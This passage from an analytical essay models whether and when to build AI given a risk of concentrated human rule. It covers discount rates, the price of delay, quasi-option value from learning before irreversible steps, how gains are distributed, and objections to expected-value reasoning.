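What follows the regime also matters. Suppose that, compared with no AI, shared control is worth 1 more each year and concentrated rule is worth 1 less, and that shared control follows when the regime falls. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse and a 2% discount rate, the later gains exactly offset the earlier losses, so C is zero. With a discount rate of 0.1%, C is about 905, but if the regime can never fall, C at that same rate is −1,000. A patient person should therefore care much more about whether a regime can end than about how it behaves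 in its first few decades. This assumes that shared control would last once established, which nobody can guarantee.

At a 2% discount rate, a person's suffering in a thousand years counts about two-billionths as much as the same suffering today. Many philosophers think the date of someone's suffering should make no difference. Still, one reason to use a small positive rate is that humanity might not exist by then. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for this reason in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change. At that rate, suffering in a thousand years counts about 37% as much as suffering now.

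The choice of rate can easily decide the question, and no experiment can show which rate is right. People may reach opposite conclusions about AI simply because they use different rates.

### The price of waiting

Delay postpones the benefits of AI, so it has to improve the odds enough to be worth the wait. Suppose B is 50, C is −50 and the chance of concentrated rule is 30% if developers go ahead now. Building now has an expected value of 20. With a discount rate of 2%, anything that happens ten years later counts about 82% as much, so a ten-year delay pays if

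0.82 × (50 − 100p) > 20

A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 30% to below about 26%. A one-year delay would need to cut it only to 29.6%, while a twenty-year delay would need to cut it to about 20%. With a discount rate of 0.1%, almost any reduction in risk would justify waiting ten years.

These figures exclude the people who would die during the delay, who are central to Bostrom's timing model. If the additional deaths counted as a loss of 5, a tenth of the value of shared control, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 19%.

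The calculation changes if C is −500 instead of −50. Building at 30% risk then has an expected value of −115, which is worse than never building, so delay has to be compared with never building. A delay would be worthwhile if it eventually brought the risk below the break-even probability of about 9%. If the risk stayed above that level, people could still decide not to build, unless someone built it anyway.

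### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the odds, because people may learn something before they commit. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the same valley back. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

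Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it by comparing two ways of deciding. One is to wait, learn which choice is better and then make it. The other is to choose now using the average expected result of each option. The difference between them is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the expected value. The difference is never negative, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

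In the example above, suppose ten years of research would show for certain whether building AI would lead to shared control or to rule by a few. Governments could then build only if the research pointed to shared control. That plan is worth 0.82 × 0.7 × 50, or about 29, compared with 20 for building now and 16 for waiting ten years without learning anything. Imperfect research could also justify the wait if it gave no false alarms and detected at least about 30% of the cases that would end badly.

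Somebody also has to obey the warning. A developer that expects to end up in charge might not stop on learning that someone will.

Arrow and Fisher, as quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), said that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which decision-makers should then weigh against its costs as usual. They didn't claim that every irreversible step is a mistake. Giving up benefits can also be irreversible, as the OECD points out about cost-benefit analysis in general. One example is a patient dying while waiting for a drug.

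Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of turning out to be harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't stop using it. The damage in each affected industry is between one and five times the industry's output. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as the years pass without a disaster. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, but almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%, because a more capable technology can also do more harm.

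In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is also better for the most dangerous industries to adopt last. Applied to power, this would mean using AI in offices and laboratories long before giving it command of police forces and armies. They also show that companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage they cause. The problem would be worse with concentrated power, because the people deciding how fast to adopt AI might gain from the harm.

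Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms show up only when people use a technology. In an invented case that follows his model, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 60% chance that it also causes damage of 2 in each. Using it for one period has an expected value of −0.2. But if users would discover any harm in that period and could then stop, the 40% chance of a safe benefit in the second period adds 0.4. The total is then 0.2, so the trial is worthwhile. If they can't stop, the total falls to −0.4. Gans accepts that irreversibility weakens his case, but he finds that a small trial can still make sense.

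Which of these models fits depends on how people would find out that power was becoming too concentrated. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in AI systems in a laboratory, without letting the systems command anything. Fisher and Hanemann think that where a project might damage the environment, people more commonly learn through this kind of research than through use. But nobody can learn in a laboratory whether a real president would obey a court if his soldiers were machines. Giving him such an army to find out would be a very poor experiment, because a bad result might make further experiments impossible.

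Waiting for signs of trouble may not reveal a planned coup. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to about 8%. That reduction is reasonable for a technology that breaks down at random, but someone planning a coup would behave well until they were ready, so quiet years would be much weaker evidence of safety.

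### Who gains, and who counts

Average consumption doesn't show how the gains from AI are distributed. Suppose AI multiplies total consumption by ten, but the richest 1% receive all of the increase. Each of them then consumes about 900 times as much as before. If γ is 1, the average gain in utility is only 0.07, compared with 2.3 if everyone had shared equally. If γ is 2, the gain is 0.01 instead of 0.9. Nearly all the benefit depends on sharing, so someone who expects a ruler to keep the gains should give almost no weight to forecasts of enormous growth.

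People would also reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, and no single decision could satisfy them all. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption to an average American, but only two and a half times their own yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American would want to stop it immediately, while the poorer person would want to continue until their consumption had risen by 71%.

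The freedom term, F, is likewise smaller for a person who already lives under a dictator than for a citizen of Denmark, so C may be positive for one and negative for the other. A single world average would settle their disagreement only if one person's gain can make up for another's loss of the vote.

Future people could matter more than everyone now alive, since there may be many more of them. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With a constant birth rate, longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and Jones adds up the wellbeing of all of them.

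Under a ruler, unlike after extinction, there would still be future people. Suppose the ruler's civilisation had a hundred times as many people as there would be without AI, each with a life half as good. Their lives would be worth fifty times as much in total. Someone who thinks it is good to create more happy people could therefore give C a very high value, while someone who cares only about how well people live would give it a low one. Their disagreement is about what makes an outcome good, so more data about AI wouldn't reduce it.

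### Objections to the whole method

An expected-value calculation can give absurd weight to a remote possibility. If someone sets B at 50 and C at minus one million, because a cruel ruler might torture people across the galaxy, the break-even probability is 0.005%. Nobody can tell whether the real probability is above or below that. It would be strange to ban or build a technology because of a number that its author could have made ten times larger with the same confidence. But ignoring extreme outcomes is no better, since a small chance of lasting cruelty is one of the main reasons to worry about concentrated power. It is probably most sensible to do the calculation with and without the extreme cases, and to distrust any conclusion that depends entirely on them.

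Many people would also refuse a gamble with a positive expected value if its worst outcome were bad enough. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a decision-maker starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by its probability. A cautious decision-maker may treat that probability as smaller than it is, for instance by squaring it. With B at 50, C at −50 and a 30% chance of concentrated rule, the ordinary expected value is 20. Squaring the 70% chance of the good outcome gives 49%, which lowers the gamble's value to −50 + 0.49 × 100, or −1, so the same facts would favour no AI.

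Jones mentions a related difficulty with his method. It treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of death is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two shouldn't count equally, and that accounting for this could make society more cautious. A single ruler of the whole world would also put everyone at risk together, as the 10% chance does.

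A different objection comes from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society shouldn't trade basic liberties for economic gains unless it is too poor to make those liberties effective. On his view, a larger income is the wrong kind of thing to compensate someone for losing the vote. The exception for poor societies matters here because hundreds of millions of people still live in extreme poverty.

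Pricing rights in dollars would also be unfair. Suppose losing the vote costs everyone 0.5 units of utility, and utility is logarithmic in consumption. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would need about $26,000 more to make up for the loss, while someone who consumes $1,000 would need about $650. A government that added up the dollars would count the first person's vote as worth forty times the second's. Adding up utility avoids this mistake, but a large enough gain for some people could still outweigh the loss of rights for others.

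One could instead treat rights as a limit on what anyone may do. A government might reject every plan with more than a 1% chance of permanent unaccountable rule, then choose the best of the rest. The allowed chance can't be zero, because a world without AI could also become a lasting dictatorship. So even someone who refuses to trade freedom for other benefits has to compare probabilities.

### What the calculation needs

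Some inputs are facts that better research could establish, while others are moral choices. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Input | Evidence so far | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of concentrated rule | Experts' and writers' guesses, plus trends in companies and police forces | Poorly |
| Gains under shared control | Forecasts of AI's growth effect from 0.2% to 30% a year | Poorly |
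| How much a ruler would share | Oil states that ranged from generous to negligent | Poorly |
| Chance of a sadistic ruler | Herd's guess of 1% to 10% for horrible outcomes | Hardly at all |
| Risk aversion | Estimates from people's ordinary choices | Fairly well for today's incomes, poorly for much larger ones |
| Value of self-government | One experiment, about ordinary countries | Partly |
| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Hundreds of past autocracies | Well for the past, hardly at all with AI |
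| Effect of delay on the odds | Arguments and invented scenarios | Hardly at all |
| Deaths during a delay | About 62 million a year from all causes | Well, except for how many AI would prevent |
| Discount rate and weight of future people | Moral argument | A choice, not a measurement |

Some of the uncertain inputs matter more than others. With B at 50 and C at −50, raising the chance of concentrated rule from 20% to 40% lowers the expected value of building AI from 30 to 10. Keeping the chance at 30% and moving C from −50 to −500 lowers it from 20 to −115. Honest estimates of how bad concentrated rule would be also differ by much larger factors than estimates of how likely it is, though people argue a lot about the likelihood. Better evidence on what rulers do when they don't need anyone, and on how long they last, would therefore probably be more useful than another survey of how likely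 concentrated rule is.

The formula is more dependable for comparing safeguards. If a safeguard lowers the chance of concentrated rule and changes nothing else, its benefit is the reduction in that chance multiplied by B − C, the gap in value between shared control and rule by a few. This calculation doesn't require knowing how either compares with no AI. In nonplus's estimate, company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 percentage points of the risk. With B at 50 and C at −50, blocking that route completely would be worth 8 units, unless people who wanted power took another route. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that stopping one route to disaster doesn't show how much the total risk has fallen.
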